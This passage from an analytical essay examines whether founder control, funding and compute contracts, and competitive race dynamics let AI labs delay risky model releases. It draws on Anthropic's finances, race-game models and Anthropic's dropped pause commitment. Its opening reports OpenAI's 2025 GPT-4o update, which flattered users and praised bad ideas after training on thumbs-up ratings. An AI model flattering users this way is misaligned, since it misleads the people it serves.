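A lab without a controlling founder has made a similar mistake. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, praised bad ideas, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced people's anger and doubts.

OpenAI explained the failure in detail a week later. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It released the update because users in the trial seemed to like the model, and later called this the wrong decision. It began withdrawing the update on April 28.

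Like the executives at Meta, the testers at OpenAI could say that something was wrong but couldn't stop the launch, and OpenAI gave more weight to what users appeared to want. So a lab can overrule caution even when no founder has voting control. OpenAI's safety committee had the power to halt a release, but a vague complaint about a model's personality may never have reached it.

OpenAI corrected its mistake in three days, X restricted Grok's image editing after about two weeks, and Meta took two years to remove teenagers' access to its companions. The problems differed in how visible they were, so OpenAI's speed doesn't necessarily reflect better governance. Anyone who used ChatGPT that weekend could notice the flattery, and OpenAI could easily withdraw the flattering version because the previous one still worked. Meta's safety staff objected in private messages that outsiders didn't see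 until 2026.

### Would ordinary investors have been more careful?

OpenAI is a fair comparison for founder control, but it doesn't show what ordinary investors would do, because a nonprofit controlled it. Investors who care only about money will want caution when they expect harm to cost the company money. A controlling founder with a small stake bears only a small share of that cost. Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of Meta, so his share of the guaranteed $12 billion is about $1.6 billion, and other shareholders bear the rest.

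The earlier example of a founder with a finished model can include this. Waiting costs the company D, but it also avoids lawsuits with an expected cost of L. She owns a fraction s of the company, puts a weight w on harm to others worth A, and values being first at B. She waits when

wA + sL > sD + B

Investors with no other concerns wait when L is greater than D. Suppose L is $3 billion, D is $2 billion, the founder owns 5 per cent, w is 0.1, A is $3 billion and B is $600 million. Waiting is worth $450 million to her, of which $150 million is her gain as a shareholder and $300 million is the value she places on a clear conscience. But she would lose $700 million by waiting, $100 million as a shareholder and $600 million in glory. She therefore releases the model, although a company run purely for its shareholders would wait.

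This is the reverse of the case in which her votes protect a costly delay. But it depends on investors expecting the lawsuits, and in 2020 few people would have predicted a settlement of this size over teenagers' use of social media. For most of the period, Meta's investors were probably more worried about slow growth than about filters.

Boards also tend to hear about delays more often than about rejected safety advice, because a postponed product lowers the sales forecast, while an ignored warning may be recorded only in an email. Suppose a chief executive makes 20 sensible delays and rejects sound safety advice 20 times. The board hears about all 20 delays but only 5 of the rejections, and it overrules 60% of the decisions it hears about. It therefore cancels 12 good delays and reverses 3 bad rejections. If all the decisions mattered equally, a founder who made the same choices but could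 ignore the board would do less harm overall.

Now suppose the chief executive makes only 5 sensible delays and rejects sound advice 40 times. The same board cancels 3 good delays and corrects 6 reckless decisions, so giving this person founder control makes things worse. The numbers are invented, but in both cases a board would do better if safety staff could report to it directly and its members were willing to act on what they heard. At a company with a controlling founder, board members would also need to know that the founder couldn't dismiss them for acting.

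## How do capital and compute needs erode a founder's freedom to wait?

A founder with most of the votes can refuse to release a model, but she still has to pay the lab's bills in the meantime. A lab with $8 billion in the bank, no revenue, and costs of $1 billion a year can wait eight years. If it moves to much larger models and spends $10 billion a year, the same money lasts less than ten months. The founder would then have to look for investors almost at once, because a large funding round takes time to arrange and a lab about to run out of cash gets poor terms.

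The founder has the same number of votes in both cases, but in the second she needs someone outside the lab to agree with her within ten months. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) may be moving toward the second case, since its deal with Nvidia will increase its compute tenfold, though SSI doesn't publish what it spends.

Frontier labs already spend at the higher rate. They rarely disclose the cost of a single training run, but Anthropic's accounts give some idea of the total. Anthropic appears to have spent roughly $6.6 billion on computing for training and experiments in the first half of 2026, or about $13 billion a year. All of its compute and infrastructure cost 55 per cent of its revenue in those six months, or about $9 billion, according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Of that, $2.4 billion went on running models for customers, according to Kahn (2026),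 in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Kahn's own figure for research and future models, $9.7 billion, looks too high because it exceeds the total for all computing. Anthropic's whole computing bill then rose by 77 per cent in one quarter, to $9.9 billion in the three months to September, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

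Spending on this scale gives several groups a hold over the founder, and her votes protect her from only some of it.

| Who or what | Source of leverage | Do the founder's votes help? |
|---|---|---|
| New investors | Can refuse the next round, or attach conditions | Against dismissal, but not against a refusal |
| Suppliers who own shares | Chips, cloud capacity and promised funding | Only in shareholder votes |
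| Long computing contracts | Payments due whatever the lab releases | No |
| Staff paid in shares | Can leave, especially together | No |
| Rivals | Can hire the team or bid for the company | Against a bid, but not against hiring |
| Public shareholders | Can sell, which lowers the share price | Against a revolt, but not against a falling price |

### New investors

Investors in a new round can ask for a board seat, a veto over certain decisions, or a product by a certain date. *Ousted* (Aran and Pollman, 2023) points out that venture investors who pay in stages have a form of control that doesn't depend on votes, because they decide whether the company gets more money. If a founder grants them a veto in return for money, it binds her however many votes she has.

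DeepSeek, in China, shows how quickly a lab's needs can outgrow its founder's resources. Liang Wenfeng funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and took no outside money until 2026. That June, DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including about 20 billion from Liang himself, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Liang told the investors that DeepSeek wanted to do anything that would make its models more intelligent, and nothing else.

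About four months later, DeepSeek raised far more in an October round of nearly $16 billion, with some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The fundraising target rose from 50 billion yuan to about 105.5 billion because so many investors wanted to take part, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. The investors included the internet company Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the state-owned China Mobile, and together they hold 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek.

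Outsiders bought about 7.5 per cent of DeepSeek in the first round. If Liang put nothing into the second, they now own just under a quarter of the company. He probably still has control, and nobody has reported that his investors set conditions on what DeepSeek releases. He had more investors than he needed, so he could have turned away any who asked for too much. But the sums are now hard for one person to match. Another 20 billion yuan from Liang would have covered only 19 per cent of the second round, compared with 40 per cent of the first.

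Yicai Global wrote that attention had turned to whether DeepSeek's commercial results could match its investors' money. Liang would find it harder to ignore that question if he had to raise a third round in a bad market. So far he has not used his independence to exercise the caution that founder control is supposed to allow, since DeepSeek publishes its models' weights for anyone to download.

### Suppliers who own shares

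A company that sells chips or cloud computing can have more leverage over a lab than an ordinary investor with the same stake, because the lab can't train or run its models without computers. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, seven technology companies bought about $26.0 billion of its shares in a private sale at the price the public paid. According to Anthropic, the buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners. Zinner noted that five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

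None of these shares carries a general vote, so the suppliers' leverage comes from contracts. Before the listing, Google had agreed to provide up to $20 billion more on certain conditions, including targets for Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. Google could defer part of the money if Anthropic missed those targets. Its purchase at the listing counted for $10 billion of this commitment. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.

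Anthropic could lose funding under these agreements by being cautious. If it held back a model and lost sales, it could miss Google's revenue targets, and Google could withhold money just when the delay had left Anthropic short of cash. If Anthropic stopped training larger models and took less capacity, it could miss Amazon's milestones even if its sales held up. Neither is an immediate danger, because Anthropic has plenty of cash after its listing and, Zinner reports, has historically exceeded the revenue targets.

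It is also hard to know whether a supplier would push for a release or a delay. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell Claude to their cloud customers but also make competing AI models (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). Anthropic pays cloud companies a fee on nearly half of its sales. If Anthropic delayed a new Claude model, Google would lose some fees, but its Gemini models would face less competition. Zinner cautions that the suppliers' contract rights don't show that any of them has pressured Anthropic.

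One of Anthropic's suppliers is a rival controlled by a single founder. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on capacity from SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Zinner reports that the payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Three months of payments at that rate would almost equal what Anthropic spent on all its computing in the third quarter. From early 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Musk could therefore withdraw a large part of Anthropic's computing in about three months, and Anthropic's founders could not use their votes to stop him.

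### Computing contracts

By early November 2026, Anthropic had signed commitments worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all of them for compute and infrastructure. Its revenue in the quarter to September was $17.0 billion, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. At that rate, Anthropic would need about 13 years of revenue to cover these commitments, even if it spent money on nothing else. Some of the contracts run for decades, so this comparison overstates the urgency.

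Anthropic's firmest commitments are to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which it must pay at least $276.2 billion in total whether or not it uses the computing capacity. It can leave these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them or, in Microsoft's case, for capacity that Microsoft never delivers. Deciding that a model is too dangerous to sell would not release Anthropic from any of the payments.

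Anthropic's customers have promised much less. Many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and in June 2026 the company had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, Kahn reported. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

If a founder has a contract to pay $5 billion next year whether or not she releases a model, the $5 billion is not a cost of waiting. But she still has to find the money, and if the delay reduces sales, she may have to borrow or sell shares to people who want the model released.

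Long contracts also make another training run look cheap, because the lab has already promised to pay for the machines and leaving them idle seems wasteful. A founder who wants to slow down could use some of them for safety tests or for running older models for customers. But a lab that has ordered enough capacity for the next three generations of models will find it awkward to stop after one, even if nobody outside is pressing for a release.

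Some of Anthropic's contracts are less binding. It can leave the SpaceXAI agreements early, so it may never spend the full $120.5 billion. The analyst Nick Patience wrote that Anthropic may end a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, a cloud company that missed a deadline, and that up to $44.6 billion with another supplier, Nscale, depends on financing that nobody has yet found. Together, these commitments make up as much as $200 billion of the total.

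Anthropic can also postpone part of its rent to Broadcom for leased equipment. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent as debt instead of cash, at 9 per cent interest, according to Rijo. The interest is added to the debt each quarter, and the rate rises to 13 per cent on debt Anthropic issues while in breach of the agreement. This would help Anthropic get through a delay, but it would then owe Broadcom more.

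### Staff paid in shares

Researchers who own shares want the price to rise and, at a private lab, they also need a buyer. If a delay reduces a lab's value by a fifth, a researcher with $5 million in shares loses $1 million on paper. She may accept that if she shares the founder's worry about the model, but will probably resent it if she doesn't.

OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 how much power employees can have. The nonprofit board that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday. It had full legal power to do so, and Microsoft had no seat on the board despite having committed about $13 billion to OpenAI. Employees had expected to sell some of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. By Monday, Microsoft had offered Altman a job, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him there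 unless the directors resigned. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Microsoft and OpenAI's staff had no vote, but together they could have left the directors in full legal control of an almost empty company. Neither could have done this as easily alone. OpenAI was worth very little without its staff, and their threat to leave was believable because Microsoft had the money and computers to employ nearly all of them.

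It is hard to say how much the share sale mattered, because many employees were also loyal to Altman and the directors never gave them a detailed reason for dismissing him. No dangerous release was known to be at stake, so the episode is only weak evidence of how staff would react to a safety delay.

A stock market listing changes this pressure. Once any initial restrictions on selling end, employees can sell their shares on the market without the lab arranging a sale, so they may be more patient about the next funding round. But when the lab announces a delay, they can see the same day how much it has cost them, and those who have already sold enough to be rich have less reason to stay.

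### Rivals

A founder with a majority can turn down an offer for the company, but she can't stop employees from leaving for other jobs. Sutskever turned down Meta's offer for SSI, and Meta hired Daniel Gross from SSI anyway. For a rival, hiring the best researchers may be nearly as useful as buying the lab, and much cheaper.

Mira Murati had an unusually strong position at Thinking Machines Lab, where she could reportedly outvote the rest of the board. The company raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion. That October one co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, left for Meta. In January 2026 OpenAI hired two more, Luke Metz and the chief technology officer, Barret Zoph, and Murati's extra votes couldn't prevent any of these departures.

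Nvidia invested in Thinking Machines in March 2026, and the lab released its first model of its own in July. Murati may have planned a summer release all along, or the departures may have forced her to hurry, since a lab that has lost several founders needs to show its remaining staff and investors that it can still build something. Unlike Sutskever, she had never promised to stay out of the market, and the company had been selling a service for adapting other labs' models since October 2025.

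A lab that waits is more vulnerable to losing researchers to rivals than one that releases regularly, because its researchers can't point to a successful product and may come to doubt that one is near. The founder can match a rival's offers, but doing so in cash shortens the lab's runway, and doing so in shares gives more people a financial interest in a higher share price.

The risk of losing researchers can also give a founder a reason to be cautious. Some researchers would leave a lab they thought was reckless, and a careful founder may find them easier to hire. This helps her only if enough good researchers care more about safety than about money or early access to the best computers.

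### Public shareholders

Heavy spending helped turn xAI from a private lab into part of a listed company. Press reports said it used about $7.8 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2025. At that pace, the $20 billion it raised in January 2026 would have lasted about two years, but SpaceX bought xAI the following month. Musk presented the deal as a way to build data centres in orbit, so money was probably not the only reason. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

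SpaceX's public shareholders can't outvote Musk, but they can sell their shares. A lower share price makes staff poorer and means SpaceX has to issue more shares to raise the same amount. A listed company also has to publish its results every quarter, so investors will ask about a fall in sales that a private lab could keep to itself. These pressures are much weaker if the company doesn't need to sell more shares and the founder doesn't mind being less rich.

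The merger may have made it easier for Musk to hold back a model, because xAI's need for capital left him in control of a larger company with more ways to pay for a delay. Anthropic's rent, at $3.1 billion a month, would come to about $37 billion a year. His company would still receive that money if he delayed a version of Grok, at least until one side cancelled. There is no sign that he has used this freedom to wait.

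Anthropic also went public because of the cost of computing. 杨 reports in *Anthropic：高昂的计算成本是推动IPO的主因* that Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said training AI models takes enormous amounts of capital and public markets are well suited to providing it. On the same day, Anthropic published an essay arguing that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development. The two positions are compatible because the essay called for an international agreement, not for Anthropic to stop alone. But the listing added many shareholders who would lose money in a pause.

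Public shareholders who wanted more caution would have trouble insisting on it. According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, they can sue to enforce the terms of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust only if they hold at least 10 per cent of the relevant voting power for a full year and keep it throughout the case. At the offer price, a holding of that size would cost tens of billions of dollars.

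### Why founders with enough votes still leave

These pressures can force a founder out of her job even if nobody has the votes to dismiss her. Aran and Pollman argue that a substantial number of founders have resigned as chief executive under pressure while they still had voting control or close to it. The causes they list are poor results, a falling share price, legal trouble, anger among staff or the public, and personal difficulties. They don't estimate how often this happens, because it is hard to measure exactly.

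Their explanation is mostly that the founder is better off leaving. Suppose she owns $4 billion of shares and expects them to lose a quarter of their value if she stays. Resigning saves her $1 billion, and she keeps her shares and perhaps her votes. Adam Neumann, a co-founder of the office company WeWork, had voting control in September 2019, when weak demand from investors led the company to postpone its stock market listing. WeWork badly needed the money from the listing, and he resigned as chief executive about a week later.

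This helps explain why Adams and Ferreira found no evidence that chief executives of dual-class companies stay in office longer than others. It also weakens the argument that voting control keeps a founder secure in office. From outside, a long delay can look much like poor performance, with lower sales, restless staff and a falling valuation. Founders tend to leave under these conditions.

The pressure is weaker on a founder with less money at stake, such as Anthropic's co-founders once they have given away most of their shares. A founder who already has more money than she wants may also care more about the lab's purpose, or her own place in history, than about the price.

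Aran and Pollman accept that these forces have limits. Some founders stay despite intense pressure, and some who leave later return or start another company. Investors may accept supervoting shares partly because they expect a founder to leave if things get bad enough. If so, they are agreeing to give the founder less protection than the share structure seems to provide.

A count of resignations would also understate the pressure. A founder may release a model earlier than she wanted to keep her job, and she would then look secure. At an AI lab this may be more likely than a resignation, since releasing one model early is a smaller sacrifice than giving up the company.

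### Can revenue restore independence?

A lab that earns enough doesn't have to ask anyone for money. Its runway is

cash / (annual spending − annual revenue)

as long as it spends more than it earns. The invented lab with $8 billion and costs of $10 billion a year lasts less than ten months with no revenue. If it earns $6 billion a year, it lasts two years. At $10 billion it can go on indefinitely, and the founder needs investors only if she wants to grow faster.

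In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing. A year later it spent little more than half of its revenue. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, then lost $567 million in the third. Rijo reports that the loss came mainly from $5.0 billion of computing on short-term contracts and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. The charge didn't use any cash, and without it Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

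Anthropic could afford a short delay. Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, a board should ask its finance chief how a 90-day delay would affect computing bills, customers, cash and staff pay. Suppose that holding back a model for 90 days cost Anthropic 25 per cent of one quarter's revenue, or $4.2 billion. The company had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and Zinner estimates that it kept about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale. The delay would use less than 2 per cent of the combined sum. That sum is about three and a half times what Anthropic's contracts require it to pay in the year from October. Dario Amodei therefore couldn't reasonably cite a lack of money as his reason for rejecting such a delay.

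The founders of Google and Meta have even more freedom to wait, because advertising pays for their companies' AI research. Page, Brin and Zuckerberg don't need a funding round to keep their labs open, so they are probably less exposed to pressure from lenders and new investors than any other founders who control AI labs. Even so, Google rushed to release a chatbot after ChatGPT came out.

A lab such as Anthropic earns most of its revenue from the models it might want to hold back. Older models keep selling during a delay, but customers can leave at any time and may switch if a rival offers something better. Revenue can therefore fund a short delay much more reliably than a long one. If revenue at the invented lab falls from $6 billion to $3 billion a year, its runway shrinks from two years to about 14 months.

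Labs also tend to give up their new independence. As revenue grows, they sign larger computing contracts for their next models, and then need more revenue to pay for them. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between two filings a week apart. Daniela Amodei has said the company doesn't want to buy more computing than it can use well, but how much it can use depends on how fast it plans to grow.

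A founder with voting control can choose to grow more slowly. She can keep several years of costs in the bank, or rent computers on contracts she can cancel. Anthropic's third-quarter loss shows what this flexibility costs, since the company paid significantly more for short-term computing than it would have under long contracts. A founder would have to pay this premium for years without knowing whether she would ever need to stop, while rivals on cheaper contracts could train larger models for the same money.

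## Does one lab's restraint help if its rivals carry on?

A founder with enough votes and money to hold back a model may still achieve very little by doing so. If a competitor releases something similar a month later, the public faces much the same danger, and the lab that waited has lost customers and perhaps its lead. The benefit of one lab waiting depends on what its rivals do next, which researchers have studied using simple models of a race.

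### A race between two labs

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the system first. The winner's system works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

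Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival winning. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. A team with an e of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with an e of 1 thinks a rival's safe, working system is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two labs, Ash and Birch, have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. Both know this, and both have an enmity of 0.5. If Ash chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 0, and Birch can beat it by choosing a safety level just under 0.5. Winning that way is worth about 0.5 to Birch, while letting Ash win is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so Birch cuts its precautions and overtakes Ash.

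Ash therefore has to cut its safety until Birch gives up. At a safety level of 0.6, Ash scores 0.2, and Birch would have to cut its safety to 0.3 to win. Winning that way is worth 0.3 to Birch, the same as letting Ash win (0.6 × 0.5), so Birch gains nothing by competing. Ash wins the race with a 40 per cent chance of disaster.

In general, if Ash leads by Δ and chooses s, Birch has to drop to s − Δ to overtake. This pays if s − Δ is more than s(1 − e), which means that the safest level at which Ash can still win is

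s = Δ / e

or 1, if Δ is larger than e. The chance of disaster is then as follows.

| Leader's advantage | Enmity 0.2 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Their model can be illustrated with two teams that have an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance averages 67 per cent, because many leads turn out to be small. Adding teams also raises the risk, which reaches 80 per cent with five teams that know no capabilities.

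The model is crude because it assumes that every precaution slows a lab down, when some safety work also makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. It also assumes that only the first lab to finish matters. The model is still useful for identifying which facts about a race determine whether a founder's restraint helps.

### What founder control changes

This model has no investors. The teams cut safety because they want to win, so a founder who can ignore every shareholder still faces the same competition. Founder control makes a lab safer only if the founder cares less about winning than investors would.

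A founder may well mind coming second more than an investor does. An investor such as Nvidia, which owns shares in several labs, doesn't lose everything if one of them comes second. A founder who believes that only his own lab can be trusted with superintelligence has an enmity close to 1, and his votes stop anyone with a calmer view from overruling him. PBS (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said the two companies were more focused on beating each other and global competitors than on safety. This is one former employee's judgement.

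Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity. If enmity differs between teams, the follower's matters most, because the leader, Ash, cuts its safety only as far as it must to keep Birch from overtaking. If Birch's founder has an enmity of 1, Ash has to choose a safety level of 0.3 to win, even if its own founder feels no enmity. If Birch's founder has an enmity of 0.3 or less, Ash can take every precaution and still win. A founder in a close second place can therefore make the race safer by minding less if the rival wins.

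Researchers have also watched people play such games. In the version in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose safe or unsafe development in each round. Safe development moves a company forward 1 step and unsafe development 1.5. The race has a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Over nine rounds, a company that always chooses unsafe development advances 13.5 steps, compared with 9 for one that always chooses safe development. But each unsafe choice raises the chance that the company loses everything at the end.

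*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) ran a similar race with human players and found that a taste for risk didn't explain their unsafe choices on its own. Their early choices, their opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind also mattered. The players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment doesn't show how willing they would be to endanger strangers. But the results suggest that a naturally cautious founder may become less cautious when a rival pulls ahead.

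### If the leader refuses to race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team responds to the others. Founder control allows for a team whose leader takes full precautions whatever the others do, and we can use the rules of Armstrong and colleagues' model to work out what would follow.

Suppose Ash takes full precautions and Birch knows it. Birch can then win with a safety level just under 0.7 and has no reason to go lower. The chance of disaster is about 30 per cent, down from 40 per cent when Ash raced. Ash loses, but because it isn't competing hard, Birch can be more careful and still win. If Ash takes only partial precautions and chooses 0.8, Birch wins at just under 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises to 50 per cent, which is higher than when Ash raced.

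Adding a third lab, Cedar, with a capability of 0.4 and the same enmity of 0.5, makes no difference while Ash is racing. But if Ash takes full precautions, Birch and Cedar race each other with a capability gap of only 0.1. Birch's safety level falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 80 per cent. The percentages apply only to this example, but the contrast probably holds more widely, and several real frontier labs are close in capability.

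Birch and Cedar would both have preferred Ash to win. A safe win for Ash is worth 0.5 to each of them, while a race between the two of them is worth 0.2 to Birch and 0.1 to Cedar. But neither can make Ash win by slowing down alone, because the other would still overtake Ash.

Economists call this a collective action problem. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, apply the idea to AI companies. They think many companies would prefer to develop AI at a level of risk close to what is best for society, but competition rewards speed, which leads each to invest less in safety. Companies can avoid this if each develops AI responsibly on the understanding that the others will too.

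This view of the labs is more hopeful than the race model's, since it assumes that they want roughly the same thing. But it is less encouraging about founder control, because a founder's votes bind only one lab and the problem is what the other labs will do.

Recent work has modelled when labs or countries would keep to an agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) considers two countries that can each race or accept a moratorium. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, so W is much like enmity. A country that races has a safety level of 0.85. Suppose this is its chance of avoiding disaster, the two countries are evenly matched, and racing against a country that has stopped guarantees a win. Racing while the other country has stopped is then worth 0.85, and a joint moratorium is worth 1 − W/2, so each country would keep to the moratorium out of self-interest if W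 were below 0.3. If W were 0.8, the moratorium would be worth only 0.6, and both would be tempted to break it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models labs that can agree to slow down but see each other's progress only after a delay. A longer delay lets a lab that cheats build a bigger lead before the others respond, which makes cheating more tempting. Secrecy may calm an open race, because rivals don't know how close they are, but it makes an agreement to slow down harder to keep. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which publishes almost nothing, would be an awkward partner in such an agreement.

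### When waiting alone can help

A leading lab can use its lead to work on safety. If it is nine months ahead, it can test a model for six months and still release it first. This works only if the lead is real and six months of work can reduce the safety problem. The lab also has to know how far ahead it is, which is difficult when rivals keep their best models private. Delaying a release while training the next model at full speed doesn't use up the lead in the same way.

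Delaying a model's wide release can also give defenders time to prepare, as Anthropic tried to do with Claude Mythos Preview. In its first weeks with selected organisations, the model found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, according to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. By then, fixing flaws quickly enough had become harder than finding them. A delay therefore has to last as long as the repairs take, and it fails if a rival sells a similar model first. Companies can repair software in months, but a few months' warning would help much less against a new biological weapon.

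A lab's restraint may set a norm that others follow. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies with such frameworks and note that these became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

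This is the best evidence that one lab can influence the rest, but the practice that spread was publishing a framework, which requires little sacrifice. Norms that require more have not lasted as well. Google's reluctance to release LaMDA ended when ChatGPT became popular. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

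People disagree more about whether a pause would alert others to the risks. Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, think it would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have pushed others to act. Anthropic's essay argues that a lone pause "accomplishes much less" than a joint one, because it would change which lab is in front without starting the wider discussion that is missing. Nobody has tried it. A leading lab that stopped selling its best product and explained why would get attention, but the US government's reaction to Fable 5 suggests that officials might respond with orders the lab neither wanted nor expected.

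A lab far behind the front changes little by waiting. In the race model, a team that can't threaten the leader has no effect on the leader's safety. If no team knows where it stands, having one fewer competitor helps a little. With an enmity of 1, going from five teams to four lowers the chance of disaster from 80 to 75 per cent. SSI has probably been in roughly this position for most of its existence. Its restraint would matter much more if its new methods put it near the front, but it would then also have much more to lose by waiting.

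### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI as capable as people across most work) before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the terms of the race model, OpenAI was promising to have no enmity towards a rival it trusted, and a leader without enmity can take more precautions.

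The promise was weak because OpenAI would decide which rivals it trusted and how close they were to AGI, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. A company in a fierce race can easily find a reason to think its competitor doesn't quite share the right values. OpenAI's new principles, published in April 2026, no longer include the promise, according to Euronews (2026), although the charter was still on its website that August. Sam Altman wrote on his blog in April that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer is to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. He was arguing against any one lab winning, but that doesn't commit OpenAI to letting another lab go first.

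### Why Anthropic dropped its pause

Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (as quoted by PC Gamer) if its safety measures couldn't keep up. Anthropic removed this commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, on February 24, 2026.

The main reason was the collective action problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. The three-lab example gives the argument some support, because the race in it became more dangerous when the leader dropped out. But any lab that thinks well of itself can use the same argument, and the argument gets stronger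 the less the lab trusts its rivals.

Anthropic gave other reasons in its announcement. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the evidence was too weak to persuade other companies or governments. American politics had turned towards competitiveness. Some of the safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting a model's weights as "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that a policy requiring a lab to pause at a threshold gives the lab a reason not to admit reaching it.

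The pause had never been as firm as many people believed. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version went much further, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent ones. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to act. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic let people think the commitment was binding.

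Anthropic replaced the pause with promises that depend on its competitors:

- If it has a "highly capable" model, one that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–24 rate into one, and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
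- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match their safety and delay until it does.

Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the race model predicts the least safety. Anthropic kept its existing protections and now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. It also added a check relevant to founder control. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally approve these reports, but if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by the risks that rivals already impose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve them.

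In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This would require participation from several well-funded labs in several countries, a way to check that each had stopped, and agreement on what would start and end the pause. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and anyone who cheated could take the lead.

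Several chief executives called for a slowdown in September, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter issue from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That month, Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and asked for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra around the same time. Calling for a joint slowdown requires little sacrifice from a lab that can keep racing until everyone agrees.

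### The critics' statement

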